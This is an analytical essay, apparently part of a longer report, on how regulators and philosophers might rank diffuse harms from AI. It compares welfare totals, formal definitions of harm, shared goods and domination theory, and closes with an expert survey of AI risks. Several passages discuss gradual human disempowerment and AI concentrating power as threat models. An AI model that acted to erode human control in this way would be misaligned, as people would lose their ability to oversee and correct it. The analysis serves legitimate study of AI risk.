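*Collective Societal Risks*, a 2026 analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that European rules have a gap because they apply mainly when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual. Lawful design choices about what to recommend, how to rank it and when to nudge people can gradually change behaviour across a whole population. Because many systems contribute, the result is hard to link to one company or one breach. The trade adviser Heidi Lund also describes economic effects. For instance, sellers may depend on algorithms to reach customers, which can act as a barrier to trade.

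This is a fair description of how the AI Act works in most cases, but it is too strong for the Digital Services Act, which already requires the largest platforms to consider lawful effects on society. The Board's recommendations partly reflect this. It wants authorities to recognise collective risks explicitly, obtain better data and supervise companies more effectively under the existing laws, and does not ask for new legislation.

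AI summaries in search results would be a good test of that advice. Operators of large search engines already have to assess their services' effects on civic discourse, so the Commission could ask whether the summaries deprive news sites and encyclopedias of the readers who sustain them. The Commission would have a much weaker basis for asking this of a company whose assistant is not part of a platform or search engine, even if that assistant had drawn away more of the people who used to write the answers.

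## Ranking by total welfare

The UN Guiding Principles take into account how grave a harm is and how many people it affects, but contain no rule for combining the two. Utilitarians combine them by adding up the gains and losses in well-being of everyone a change affects, and prefer the outcome with the highest total, or aggregate welfare. Economists do much the same with sums of money in cost-benefit analysis.

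This method requires knowing how much people gain or lose, but not who they are. In the voice-cloning case, an analyst can add up the savings that 30 extra pensioners lost without knowing which of the 130 they were. She can also compare two policies under which different people will be born, because she only needs the totals.

Very small losses count too. The AI assistant's million users gain 10 million units of well-being between them and lose 20 million, so the analyst records a net loss of 10 million, although nobody could have noticed the effect of any single act. She can then rank this loss against other harms. Suppose an agency's system wrongly refuses housing benefit to 500 families. Each family loses 4,000 units, for a total of 2 million. A regulator who could prevent only one of these harms ought to prevent the assistant's, which is five times as large. The users' acceptance of the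 assistant's terms makes no difference, because each person's use still reduced the others' combined well-being by 20 units.

### Why not count the people who lose?

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that counting the people who end up worse off, without measuring the size of each loss, can produce a circular ranking. In its invented example, doctors have three options for patients with latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a form that resists even strong drugs. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a form that resists only weak drugs.

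Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half the patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. Yet no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds of them. A hospital that always switched to the option that helped more people than it harmed could cycle through the three options forever.

An average or a total cannot do this, because each option gets a single number. If the six possible results are scored from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, all three options average 3.5 and tie. Other scores would break the tie, but someone has to choose them, and most of the difficulties with welfare totals come from that choice.

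### Harm measured from a default

A total ranks outcomes, but it does not settle which of them are harms. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a formal definition, intended partly for autonomous systems, which have no informal understanding of harm to fall back on. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and set a default utility. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

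- her outcome has a lower utility than the default;
- the act, rather than some alternative act, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Like Thompson's test of whether an act is a cause, Beckers and colleagues' account of causation rules out the excuse that something else would have done the same damage. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack too, so on a simple comparison it did him no harm. Their account allows the analyst to hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Without the heart attack he would then have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. If a company's rivals would have sold a worse product, the company still did harm, but not what the definition calls strict harm, and it could argue that it was justified.

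The definition also applies to groups. In the earlier case, 500,000 contributors left a website that would have survived only if 400,001 of them had stayed. No single departure caused the closure, but any 400,001 departures together did, and every contributor who left belonged to such a group.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers give the harm a size:

harm = min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*

Here *u* is the utility the person ends up with, *u′* is what she would have had under the alternative, and *d* is the default. If the result is zero or less, there is no harm.

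Suppose a benefits agency replaces the officials who answer its telephone with an AI system. A claimant's situation is worth 0.8 with officials, 0.6 with the AI system and 0.3 with no telephone service. If the default is the service claimants are used to, *d* is 0.8 and the agency has harmed each of them by 0.2. If the default is no service, perhaps because most agencies in the country have never had a telephone line, *d* is 0.3 and nobody has been harmed. If benefit is measured as the gain above the default, each claimant has instead gained 0.3. For 100,000 claimants, changing the default turns a harm of 20,000 units into a benefit of 30,000, although the telephone service is the same.

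*Quantifying Harm* allows different defaults for harms and benefits. With 0.8 for harms and 0.3 for benefits, the AI system would count as both.

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. They suggest that an American waiter who gets no tip has been harmed, while a waiter in a European country where nobody expects tips has not. Jonathan Richens and two co-authors, who proposed a rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), object that an act can cause a person's utility to be lower than the default without being what we would want to call a harm. Beckers and colleagues' definition can also miss a loss that leaves a person above the default. If the default is 0.5, a robber who lowers a rich woman's utility from 0.9 to 0.6 does her no harm under the definition. Beckers and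 colleagues can answer that the default depends on the context, and that hers should be 0.9.

Beckers and colleagues also find a fault in the rival definition, which compares the act with a default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and her patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug, her treatment does not count as harm under this definition, because she did what the default required. An AI company could use the same loophole by arguing that the default is whatever the rest of the industry does.

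A utilitarian ranks the officials above the AI system, and the AI system above no telephone service, whatever the default. But an agency that tried only to avoid harm would have no reason to prefer the officials if the default were 0.3. The problem of choosing a default therefore comes from the concept of harm, and a regulator choosing between policies can avoid it by comparing total welfare. She faces it again when she has to compare the sizes of harms, because a policy's total welfare does not show how much harm the policy does.

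### Private gains have prices

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money. They made each person one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion, though the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

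Nobody has a comparable figure for the damage to shared goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list loss of expertise among the effects they leave out. To cancel an annual gain of $172 billion, the damage would have to cost each of the 206 million American adults under 65 about $70 a month. That seems high for the harm from out-of-date programming answers, but perhaps not for the combined harm to courts, public knowledge and political influence.

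The users' figure may also be misleading because each person in the survey considered giving up AI while everyone else kept it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers asked American college students about giving up TikTok both on their own and along with others.

| What would change for four weeks | Average value |
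|---|---|
| The student alone gets access, and others use TikTok as now | Would pay $55 for access |
| The same, but fewer students on campus use TikTok | Would pay $39 for access |
| TikTok is off for the whole campus (users' answers) | Would pay $24 to have it off |
| The same, with nonusers' answers included | Would pay $43 to have it off |

The most common explanation was fear of missing out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the journal article reporting these results, concludes that the students' welfare from TikTok and Instagram is positive on the standard measure but negative once the harm of being a nonuser is included, so using only the $55 would give the wrong sign.

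There is some evidence of similar pressure with AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, an experimental study of parents, social forces raised what they would pay for unrestricted AI tools for their teenagers' education by more than 60%. When told about possible bad effects, more parents favoured banning AI in schools, but they would still pay as much for their own child's access. What parents will pay therefore does not reflect their concern.

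AI assistants may still turn out differently from TikTok, because much of their use has nothing to do with other people. Many users might want to keep them even if they could switch them off for everyone. A survey could ask them, so the missing price is mainly a failure of measurement. Better questions could reduce that failure but not remove it, since people cannot put a price on a loss they have not noticed. For example, the younger sister who never knew the old benefits service would pay nothing to bring it back.

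### Who gets the gains

Half of the users in the 2026 survey would give up their AI tools for about $11.40 a month, but the average is $124.50 because a minority value them very highly. If the damage to public knowledge cost every adult under 65 $12 a month, about half the users and all 91 million nonusers would be worse off on balance. That is roughly 149 million of 206 million people, yet total welfare would still be about $143 billion a year higher.

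A utilitarian can reply that dollars are a poor measure of well-being, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Correcting for this might not change much here, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly associated with how much people valued AI. Even if well-being were measured perfectly, a large gain for a few could still fully offset small losses to many in a simple sum.

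*Quantifying Harm* discusses an example by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which one person must die to spare a very large number of people a headache. If losses add up across people, enough headaches are worse than the death. Some people find this absurd, though most accept a similar trade-off when they allow cars to travel fast enough to kill. Anyone who thinks thinly spread damage to public knowledge could matter more than a few deaths also assumes that small losses add up.

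An analyst who dislikes the result can give large individual losses extra weight, for instance by squaring each person's loss before adding. The 500 families then score 500 × 4,000², or 8 billion, and the million users of the assistant score 1,000,000 × 10², or 100 million. The refusals, which ranked below the assistant before, now count for 80 times as much as it does. She has to square each person's overall loss, because if she squared the effects one by one, at 0.00002 units each, the million million effects would add up to only 400 and the harm would almost disappear.

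*Quantifying Harm* also considers a penalty for harms that fall more heavily on an identifiable group. This would rank a biased facial recognition system higher, as many people would wish, but it would also lower the relative ranking of every harm whose victims nobody can identify.

Surveys cannot settle how much weight to give large or unequal losses. This is a flaw in the theory, but a utilitarian can fix it by accepting weights and still hold that only well-being counts. The loss of influence is harder to deal with. If people are unhappy about losing their say, leaving that unhappiness out of the total is a measurement error. But if AI systems look after them so well that they never miss it, there is no unhappiness to count, and anyone who still sees a loss must value influence for reasons other than welfare.

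### Losses that arrive late

Analysts usually give a future loss less weight than a present one. They divide it by 1 + *r* once for each year of delay, where *r* is the discount rate. At 1%, a loss of $1 billion in a hundred years counts as $370 million today. At 5%, it counts as $7.6 million.

The discount rate matters greatly for harms that build up slowly. In the invented example from the knowledge-collapse model, an assistant with a precision of 4 makes the first six cohorts better off and every later one worse off. If each cohort's welfare counts for about 7% less than the previous cohort's, the early gains and later losses roughly cancel. The assistant does net harm at lower rates and net good at higher ones.

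How steep a discount rate of 7% per cohort is depends on the length of a cohort. If a cohort is one year's intake of trainees, approving the assistant requires counting the well-being of people ten years from now at about half that of people today, which few would defend. If a cohort is a 25-year generation, the rate is less than 0.3% a year, and a very slight preference for the present is enough to approve the assistant.

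One of the two common reasons for discounting applies only to money. If people in fifty years are richer, an extra dollar will be worth less to them, so economists discount future dollars according to how fast they expect incomes to grow. That forecast may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter here. If people come to depend on institutions that no longer need them and end up poorer, their dollars should count for more than ours.

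The other reason for discounting is that later well-being counts for less simply because it is later. Many utilitarians reject this because they count everyone equally, and would discount later well-being only for the chance that nobody will be alive to have it. Beckers and colleagues mention that their definition of harm inherits the question of discounting future generations from utility. The definition does not answer that question, and neither does the instruction to add up welfare. Better income forecasts cannot determine how much weight later people should get, so the theory itself has to specify it.

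### Losses that nobody can undo

The agency with 40 experienced officers could hand all its decisions to an AI system now and dismiss the officers. Suppose the system has a 70% chance of working well, for a gain of 100 million units, and a 30% chance of failing when nobody is left to take over, for a loss of 200 million. The expected gain is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 million units. An analyst who compares this with never using the system would approve the plan.

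The agency could also keep its officers during a five-year trial and adopt the system only if it works. The delay reduces the gain to 80 million, so the expected result is 0.7 × 80, or 56 million, which is 46 million more than adopting the system at once. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open an option value. It depends on how hard the decision is to reverse. If the agency could rehire its officers cheaply, so that a failure would lose only 40 million, adopting the system immediately would be worth 58 million and waiting would be slightly worse.

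The first calculation went wrong because the analyst left out an option, not because the theory is at fault. Measurement is a serious difficulty, however, because nobody has a reliable probability that a society will permanently lose influence over its government, or a reliable figure for how much harm that would do. A trial helps only if the harm appears while it is running. If the officers' absence starts to matter after twenty years, a five-year trial delays the benefits and reveals almost nothing.

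It is better to give a permanent loss a finite value than to treat it as infinitely bad, as some people would. If it were infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would outrank any number of certain deaths, and two such risks would tie even if one was a million times more likely. When recovery is possible, an analyst can include what people would give up to recover in the total. In the knowledge-collapse model, that is what they lose by doing without AI advice while they rebuild their knowledge. A loss that people can't recover from needs a finite figure of its own, and people will disagree about it.

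### Whoever can do it most cheaply

For a utilitarian, the duty to reduce a harm falls on whoever can do so at the lowest cost, whether or not they caused it. This rule always assigns the duty to someone, even when the harm has no culprit. If a national library could keep an open archive of programming answers up to date for $1 million a year, and the AI companies, which have never run an archive, would need $3 million, then the library should do the work.

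Critics find this unfair, because the companies profited from the answers and the library did nothing wrong. A utilitarian can meet much of the objection by separating who does the work from who pays for it. The companies could reimburse the library's $1 million, which would change total welfare very little, since one party loses what the other gains. Utilitarianism also gives a reason to charge them, because a company that expects to pay for damage to shared goods will try to do less of it. Where ten companies compete, a legislature can often address the harm at the lowest cost, because it can bind them all at once.

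The objection is stronger when the victim is the person who could prevent the harm most easily. Suppose the woman who was refused housing benefit could find the mistake about her income in ten minutes, because she knows what she earns, while an official would need forty. A rule that made applicants check the system's figures would save half an hour per case. The agency could not easily compensate them, since assessing and paying thousands of tiny claims might cost more than the saved time was worth. Applicants who found the check hardest, such as those who read the language poorly, would also be the most likely to lose their benefit.

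A utilitarian can count those losses and, if they are large enough, conclude that the official should do the checking. But her reason would be that this results in less loss overall. To the applicant, that reason is irrelevant, because the agency owed her a correct decision and auditing its software was not her responsibility. More accurate figures would not settle this disagreement, which is about whether one person can owe something to another regardless of total welfare.

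## Ranking by shared goods and by power

If AI systems looked after people so well that nobody missed having a say, total well-being would be no lower. Anyone who still thinks something has been lost needs another measure, such as the value of shared goods, which people can have only together, or the power that some people hold over others. Some philosophers would instead drop the concept of harm and ask only how bad the outcome is.

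### Good for us, rather than for each of us

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that some goods are irreducibly social, meaning that one cannot explain their value by looking at people one at a time. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, contrasts these goods with clean air and national defence. Nobody can have clean air or national defence without their neighbours having them too, but Taylor still considers them decomposable, because the value of clean air is just what it does for each person who breathes it. He thinks language and culture are irreducibly social. For example, a sentence has meaning only within a system of meanings that already exists, so nobody could build a language by adding up sentences.

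Suppose the residents of a town all read the same newspaper, and then each switches to an AI assistant that picks accurate stories for them. Each resident is individually as well informed as before. But at a council meeting about a new bypass, few people have read the same things, so they spend the first half hour establishing the facts. The town has lost a shared set of topics, and testing residents one at a time would not reveal that loss.

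Taylor's idea covers only part of the damage to public knowledge, because a student can use an archive of answers on their own. It fits best where people need to know what others know, or need shared standards for what counts as a good argument.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas sides with the reductionist. He argues that nothing can be valuable unless it is valuable to someone, so every group good is really a good for individuals. Keba thinks this misses Taylor's point, since Taylor agrees that goods are always good for individuals and claims only that some of them make no sense for an individual in isolation. The objection does defeat a stronger view, on which a shared good deserves protection even if it benefits nobody. If software kept the website going by posting and answering questions long after the last programmer had stopped reading, nobody would have a reason to pay for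 it.

But if shared goods always benefit people, a utilitarian can include them in the total by comparing the whole town with and without its newspaper. The TikTok researchers did something similar when they asked students what they would pay to have the app turned off for the whole campus. Taylor could reply that people get their standards for judging whether their lives are going well from their culture. A generation that grew up without common public debate might be satisfied, and asking what its members would pay to restore it would measure the loss by standards that the loss had already changed.

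### Counting what depends on a good

Taylor values culture because people could not choose or act without it. This suggests that a loss is worse when more of the other things people value depend on what was lost, though Taylor does not rank harms himself.

If we rank the loss of shared goods by how many other goods depend on them, the order can change with how we divide those other goods. Suppose schools, medicine and elections depend on reliable public knowledge, while contracts and elections depend on courts. Knowledge supports three goods and courts support two, so losing knowledge ranks as worse. If we instead count contracts as three goods (jobs, tenancies and sales), courts support four and the order reverses, although nothing in the world has changed. Counting also treats damage as destruction, but a court with a backlog still enforces contracts, just later.

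Keba's own objection to Taylor is broader. The culture that makes choice possible depends in turn on physical and biological facts. People could not have come to see death as a release from suffering, for example, if nobody died. Keba thinks Taylor has no good reason to stop at culture, and doubts that any practical advice can follow from a view that values every precondition of choice. For ranking harms, one could reply that only the preconditions somebody may damage matter, which would exclude gravity, for instance.

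A more robust method is to ask which losses people could repair. One shared good ranks above another if people who kept the first could restore the second, but not the other way round. A society that can still change course together can rebuild a lost archive, but a society left with only the archive may be unable to regain that ability. This result does not depend on how anyone divides up the goods. The method does not rank courts against public knowledge, because a society with either could probably rebuild the other.

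### Power over people who are doing well

In Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, the harm lies in being in another's power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could. Interference alone is not domination, since a stranger who happens to take your favourite seat on the train has no such power over you, and an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drinks.

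The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without the fear or deference that another's power might inspire. Because a rich person can fail this test, Pettit's theory applies to the future considered in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over the direction of their civilisation.

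A defender of total welfare can also value influence, as insurance. People who can overrule an AI system are safer if it starts to treat them badly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) asks whether human control has any value beyond this insurance and leaves the question open, but points out that Pettit's tradition answers yes. Pettit distinguishes people who escape interference because the powerful happen to like them from people who are more or less invulnerable to it. (The paper also sets aside an awkward consequence. If an AI system could itself be a victim of domination, a human power to override it at any time, for any reason, would be a case of it.)

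It is unclear what would make people invulnerable to an AI system. According to the Encyclopedia, Pettit denies that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination. He requires external checks, or an internal obstacle as disabling as a deep neurosis. By that standard, a ministry's AI system that has the power to stop anyone's income but always decides not to dominates the public. A system that could not stop payments might not dominate the public, but whoever could rebuild it would still have that power.

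Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett disagree about which checks are enough. In Lovett's earlier work, effective rules that everyone knows reduce domination even if the people subject to them had no part in writing them. A benefits agency that published its rules and followed them exactly would mostly satisfy him. Pettit would ask whether claimants, as citizens, had any control over the rules. Both would object to the court whose judges cannot explain its system's judgments, because the public doesn't know what rules the system follows.

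A theory this sensitive to unused power risks implying that domination is everywhere, which philosophers call the problem of "cheap domination". Hamilton gives the example of a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who has to use a private browser window so that targeted adverts do not spoil the surprise. He has a real grievance, but nobody should rank it near slavery. A usable ranking would have to account for how important the exposed choices are, how easily people can leave the relationship and whether they can contest what happens to them.

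### When nobody holds the power

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes it as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, and Lovett writes that to be dominated is "to have a master", but in gradual disempowerment it is hard to say who the master would be.

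Many organisations may dominate the same person. If a woman's bank, employer and benefits agency all use systems whose decisions she cannot contest, each organisation dominates her in the ordinary way, and the theory accounts for that part of the loss. It is harder to apply when people lose influence that no organisation gains, as when voters still choose their ministers but the ministers cannot assess the AI advice they approve.

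One could treat the organisations together as the master, but only with a limit on which groups count. Any crowd could gang up on any person, so counting every possible coalition would imply that everyone is dominated. The Encyclopedia explains that List and Pettit count only groups organised to act together. Lovett also counts a "latent team", whose members are ready to cooperate. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant faces a latent team, because any diner who tries to remove him can expect help from the others. The ten AI companies would be a latent team if they could rely on one another to cut off a critic, but not if they merely compete.

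AI systems themselves are another candidate. Hamilton reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's view that algorithms have no will and therefore cannot dominate. On their view, replacing officials with algorithms could even reduce domination by removing human discretion, moods and prejudice. They add the condition that the people behind the algorithm must answer to the citizens it affects.

Rafeeq Hasan's *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) rejects the claim that domination requires a master. It argues that institutions themselves dominate people, so that labour law dominates the worker. William Clare Roberts finds a related idea in Marx, for whom the market forces producers to make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. A company that automates because its rivals have is in a closely similar position. Defenders of Pettit reply that only agents dominate, and that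 institutions and markets help them do so.

Hasan and Dorothea Gädeke also tie domination to unequal standing, which avoids treating every social pressure as domination. Their version applies when executives keep their influence and cleaners lose theirs. But if everyone loses influence equally, there may be no person of higher standing, and the theory is least useful when everyone has lost all influence.

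It seems better to count the loss of shared control as a harm separate from domination. A population that can no longer reverse a decision it once could is worse off, whether or not anyone gained the power it lost. This departs from Pettit, who objects to subjection to somebody. But it keeps the Encyclopedia's distinction between social structures and the weather, which is that structures result from human activity and people can reasonably complain about them.

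The remedy is also unclear. People who object to a dominating institution can usually reform it, replace its officials or narrow its powers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that these changes cannot address power that comes from an AI system's far greater ability and not from the design of any institution. An independent central bank is acceptable partly because legislators can change its mandate and sometimes do. A legal power to overrule an AI system is of little use to people who cannot tell when to use it.

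### Doing without the concept of harm

Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to an interest, held that some evils harm nobody. In *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, he answers a challenge from the British judge Patrick Devlin to liberals who would punish only harmful acts. Judges give more blameworthy offenders heavier sentences, so Devlin thought liberals must either accept laws against harmless wrongdoing or stop adjusting sentences to blame. Feinberg thinks they can avoid both. If he is right, a consideration that cannot justify banning something may still count in other decisions. A regulator could accept that the website's decline harms nobody and still count it as bad when deciding what to fund.

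The philosopher Ben Bradley went further in 2012 and recommended that moral theorists avoid the notion of harm entirely. He thought the counterfactual test failed badly in cases like the two fires. The test also has trouble with omissions. Suppose a programmer drafts an answer to a student's question, then deletes it. The student would have been better off if the programmer had posted it, so the test implies that she harmed him.

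Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, accepts five of the seven requirements that Bradley sets for a theory of harm, including that it should fit our judgments about cases. He agrees that several existing theories fail, but makes a modest case for another. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* also offers a new definition and notes that much depends on having one, including the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Alastair Norcross denies that "this act harms that person" ever states a fundamental moral fact, while *Some Acts Really Harm* replies that his arguments should not stop moral theorists from using the standard test. Tahzib would give up the concept of harm, along with other intermediate concepts such as reasonableness, and compare whole theories of morality and justice directly.

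For ranking purposes, the sceptics are largely right, because a regulator can ask how bad the website's decline is without first deciding whether it counts as a harm. But she still needs a measure of badness, so the disagreement over whether to use welfare, shared goods or power remains.

Ranking outcomes alone also leaves out what the agency owed the woman it wrongly refused. An equally poor woman who was never eligible has no such complaint against it.

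### Four harms under four conceptions

The conceptions can be compared on four invented cases:

- An agency's system wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people.
- Open programming answers go out of date, and 5 million programmers each lose ten hours a year.
- The court in the earlier queue example has a wait of 3.6 months after a year of extra filings.
- A population of 100 million gradually loses its influence over its government, while living standards hold up.

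A ranking by rights puts the refusals first, since each applicant had a claim against the agency. The backlog comes second, because litigants have a right to a hearing within a reasonable time but a wait of 3.6 months may not breach it. On Raz's theory, the programmers have at most a joint right. The population can complain if its government handed over decisions without consulting it, but not about thousands of private purchases that had the same effect. The theory gives no way to compare these last two cases with each other or with the backlog.

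**Total welfare.** Suppose a wrong refusal does 4,000 units of harm, as before, a lost hour does 1 and a month's wait in court does 50. The refusals then do 4 million units of harm and the lost hours 50 million a year. The 15,600 people who file in the court's first year wait 1.8 months on average, which does about 1.4 million. The order of the first two is fairly secure, because the lost hours would fall below the refusals only if each programmer lost less than 48 minutes a year, though nobody has measured how much time they actually lose. The backlog could move up the ranking over time. If filings return to their old level of 1,000 a month and the court never clears the queue, the backlog's total harm passes that of the refusals early in the third year. The loss of influence can't be ranked until somebody knows whether people will end up better or worse off.

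**Shared goods.** If we rank the harms by whether people could repair them, the loss of influence is the worst, and the harms to public knowledge and the court are unranked. The refusals are the least serious, because an agency can correct 1,000 errors and carry on. That is hard to accept, since some of the 1,000 people wrongly refused may have lost their homes.

The loss of influence also ranks first by power, provided that it counts even when no one holds power over the people who lose it. The refusals matter less for the money than for whether anyone could hold the agency accountable. If a quick appeal limits the agency's power, the court backlog may be worse, because a landlord who breaks a lease has 3.6 months before a judge hears the case. If appeals go through the same backlogged court, each harm makes the other worse. The lost hours rank last while the AI companies compete, since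 a dissatisfied programmer can change assistants. They would rank higher if one company owned the only up-to-date store of answers.

| Conception | Order, worst first | What it cannot order |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Refusals; backlog | Public knowledge and loss of influence, against each other or the backlog |
| Total welfare | Public knowledge; refusals; backlog | Loss of influence, without a forecast of well-being |
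| Shared goods | Loss of influence; public knowledge and backlog; refusals | Public knowledge against the backlog |
| Power | Loss of influence; refusals and backlog; public knowledge | Refusals against the backlog, without details of appeals; loss of influence, if domination needs a master |

No pair of harms keeps the same order under all four conceptions. Averaging across the conceptions might produce a single ranking. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* does something similar with 11 ethical theories, rating how directly each one condemns each of 11 categories of harm. The scale works out as 3 points for direct condemnation, 2 for indirect and 1 for conditional. Physical or medical harm averages 2.91, social, cultural and political harm 2.73, and financial or occupational harm 1.91. These averages would rank damage to public knowledge above a lost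 benefit, if the benefit counts as financial.

However, the ratings apply to whole categories, so one misleading article scores the same as the ruin of a national archive. Utilitarianism and rights-based ethics both directly condemn the social and financial categories, so the gap between those categories' scores comes entirely from other theories, such as the ethics of care and pragmatism. Choosing different theories or weighting them unequally could change the order.

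The five tests show where each conception falls short.

| Test | Rights | Total welfare | Shared goods | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers the loss | Only where someone holds a claim | Misses lost influence if people stay content | Barely registers the refusals | Barely registers the lost hours |
| Gives it a size | Only by counting violations | Yes | Only in lopsided cases | Roughly, by the people and choices exposed |
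| Compares it with deaths or discrimination | Puts violations first, but not by how much | Yes | No | Discrimination, but not accidental deaths |
| Users' consent does not silence it | Only for rights held jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes, since a willing servant still has a master |
| Points to someone who should act | For the refusals, but rarely for the others | Whoever can do so most cheaply | No | Whoever holds the power, if anybody does |

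Total welfare fails only the first test, and an analyst could fix this by counting the loss of influence separately from any effect on well-being. At 0.04 units for each of the 100 million people, the loss would equal the 1,000 refusals. At 0.5 units, it would equal a year of the programmers' lost hours. Pettit's theory supports a figure above zero but gives no way to choose between 0.04 and 0.5.

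## How experts rank these harms and what their scale assumes

Theory alone does not settle how a gradual loss of influence compares with a wrongly refused benefit, so one can ask people who study AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. The experts rated the concentration of power and the spread of false information almost level with weapons and cyberattacks. The significance of this result depends on the rating scale, which had to make deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy comparable.

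Few other rankings exist. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier surveys were mostly about the risk from AI as a whole. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* lists its 13 categories alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with context and time.

### How the experts answered

The researchers used the Delphi method, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts read the panel's ratings and written reasons and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

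Each expert rated only the risks she knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, she distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). She did this once for business as usual, in which organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

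| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

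The five highest means are within 0.05 points of each other. The chances of catastrophe differ more, although the intervals overlap. False information is the least likely of the five to become a catastrophe, but its mean is nearly as high because the experts expect it to do slightly more harm when no catastrophe occurs. Without the catastrophic outcomes, its mean is about 3.2, compared with 3.1 for dangerous capabilities.

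The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is probably too high. Saeri and colleagues treat the percentages as a summary of the panel's beliefs, not as reliable frequencies. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be unusually worried about them. In earlier tournaments, forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although one of those tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. If the experts overestimate every risk by a similar amount, their ranking of the risks could still be right.

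The list also only loosely matches the harms to public knowledge, institutions and human influence. "False information" means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, while "loss of consensus reality" covers personalised misinformation that leaves people without shared facts. Neither covers programmers who stop posting answers, and no entry covers a court with too many filings. "Power centralization" implies that somebody gains the power other people lose, which need not happen in gradual disempowerment. "Loss of human agency" fits gradual disempowerment better, but it also covers individuals who rely too heavily on an assistant.

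Some of the listed harms cause others. "Competitive dynamics" describes a race that leads companies to release unsafe systems, and the people those systems hurt could also be counted under weapons or fraud. One panellist rated lack of transparency very low because any harm it does shows up under other entries.

### What worried them most

Saeri and colleagues also showed every expert all 24 risks and asked which three worried them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk. Three of these five risks concern who holds power or what people can know.

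Overreliance on AI shows the most noticeable gap between the vote and the severity scores, ranking 8th as a concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem more striking, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale does not measure.

The written comments give some support to the second explanation. One expert who chose overreliance deliberately passed over likely harms that governments and companies could soon fix, such as data leaks, in favor of risks that are hard to prevent and possibly irreversible. This expert argued that overreliance grows unnoticed until institutions depend on it. The severity scale would score a temporary and a permanent loss of skill the same, although it grades environmental damage by whether it can be reversed and includes permanent authoritarian rule.

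Another expert chose loss of human agency because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes may all fall within the next five years, even if the outcomes come later. An estimate of harm up to 2030 does not reflect that reason. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because experts' answers about a longer period would have been much more speculative. That choice is sensible for cyberattacks but poor for the benefits agency that stops training recruits, because its applicants may notice nothing within that time.

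### One scale for ten kinds of harm

The experts assigned their percentage points with the help of a severity rubric, a table that defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of its ten columns show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
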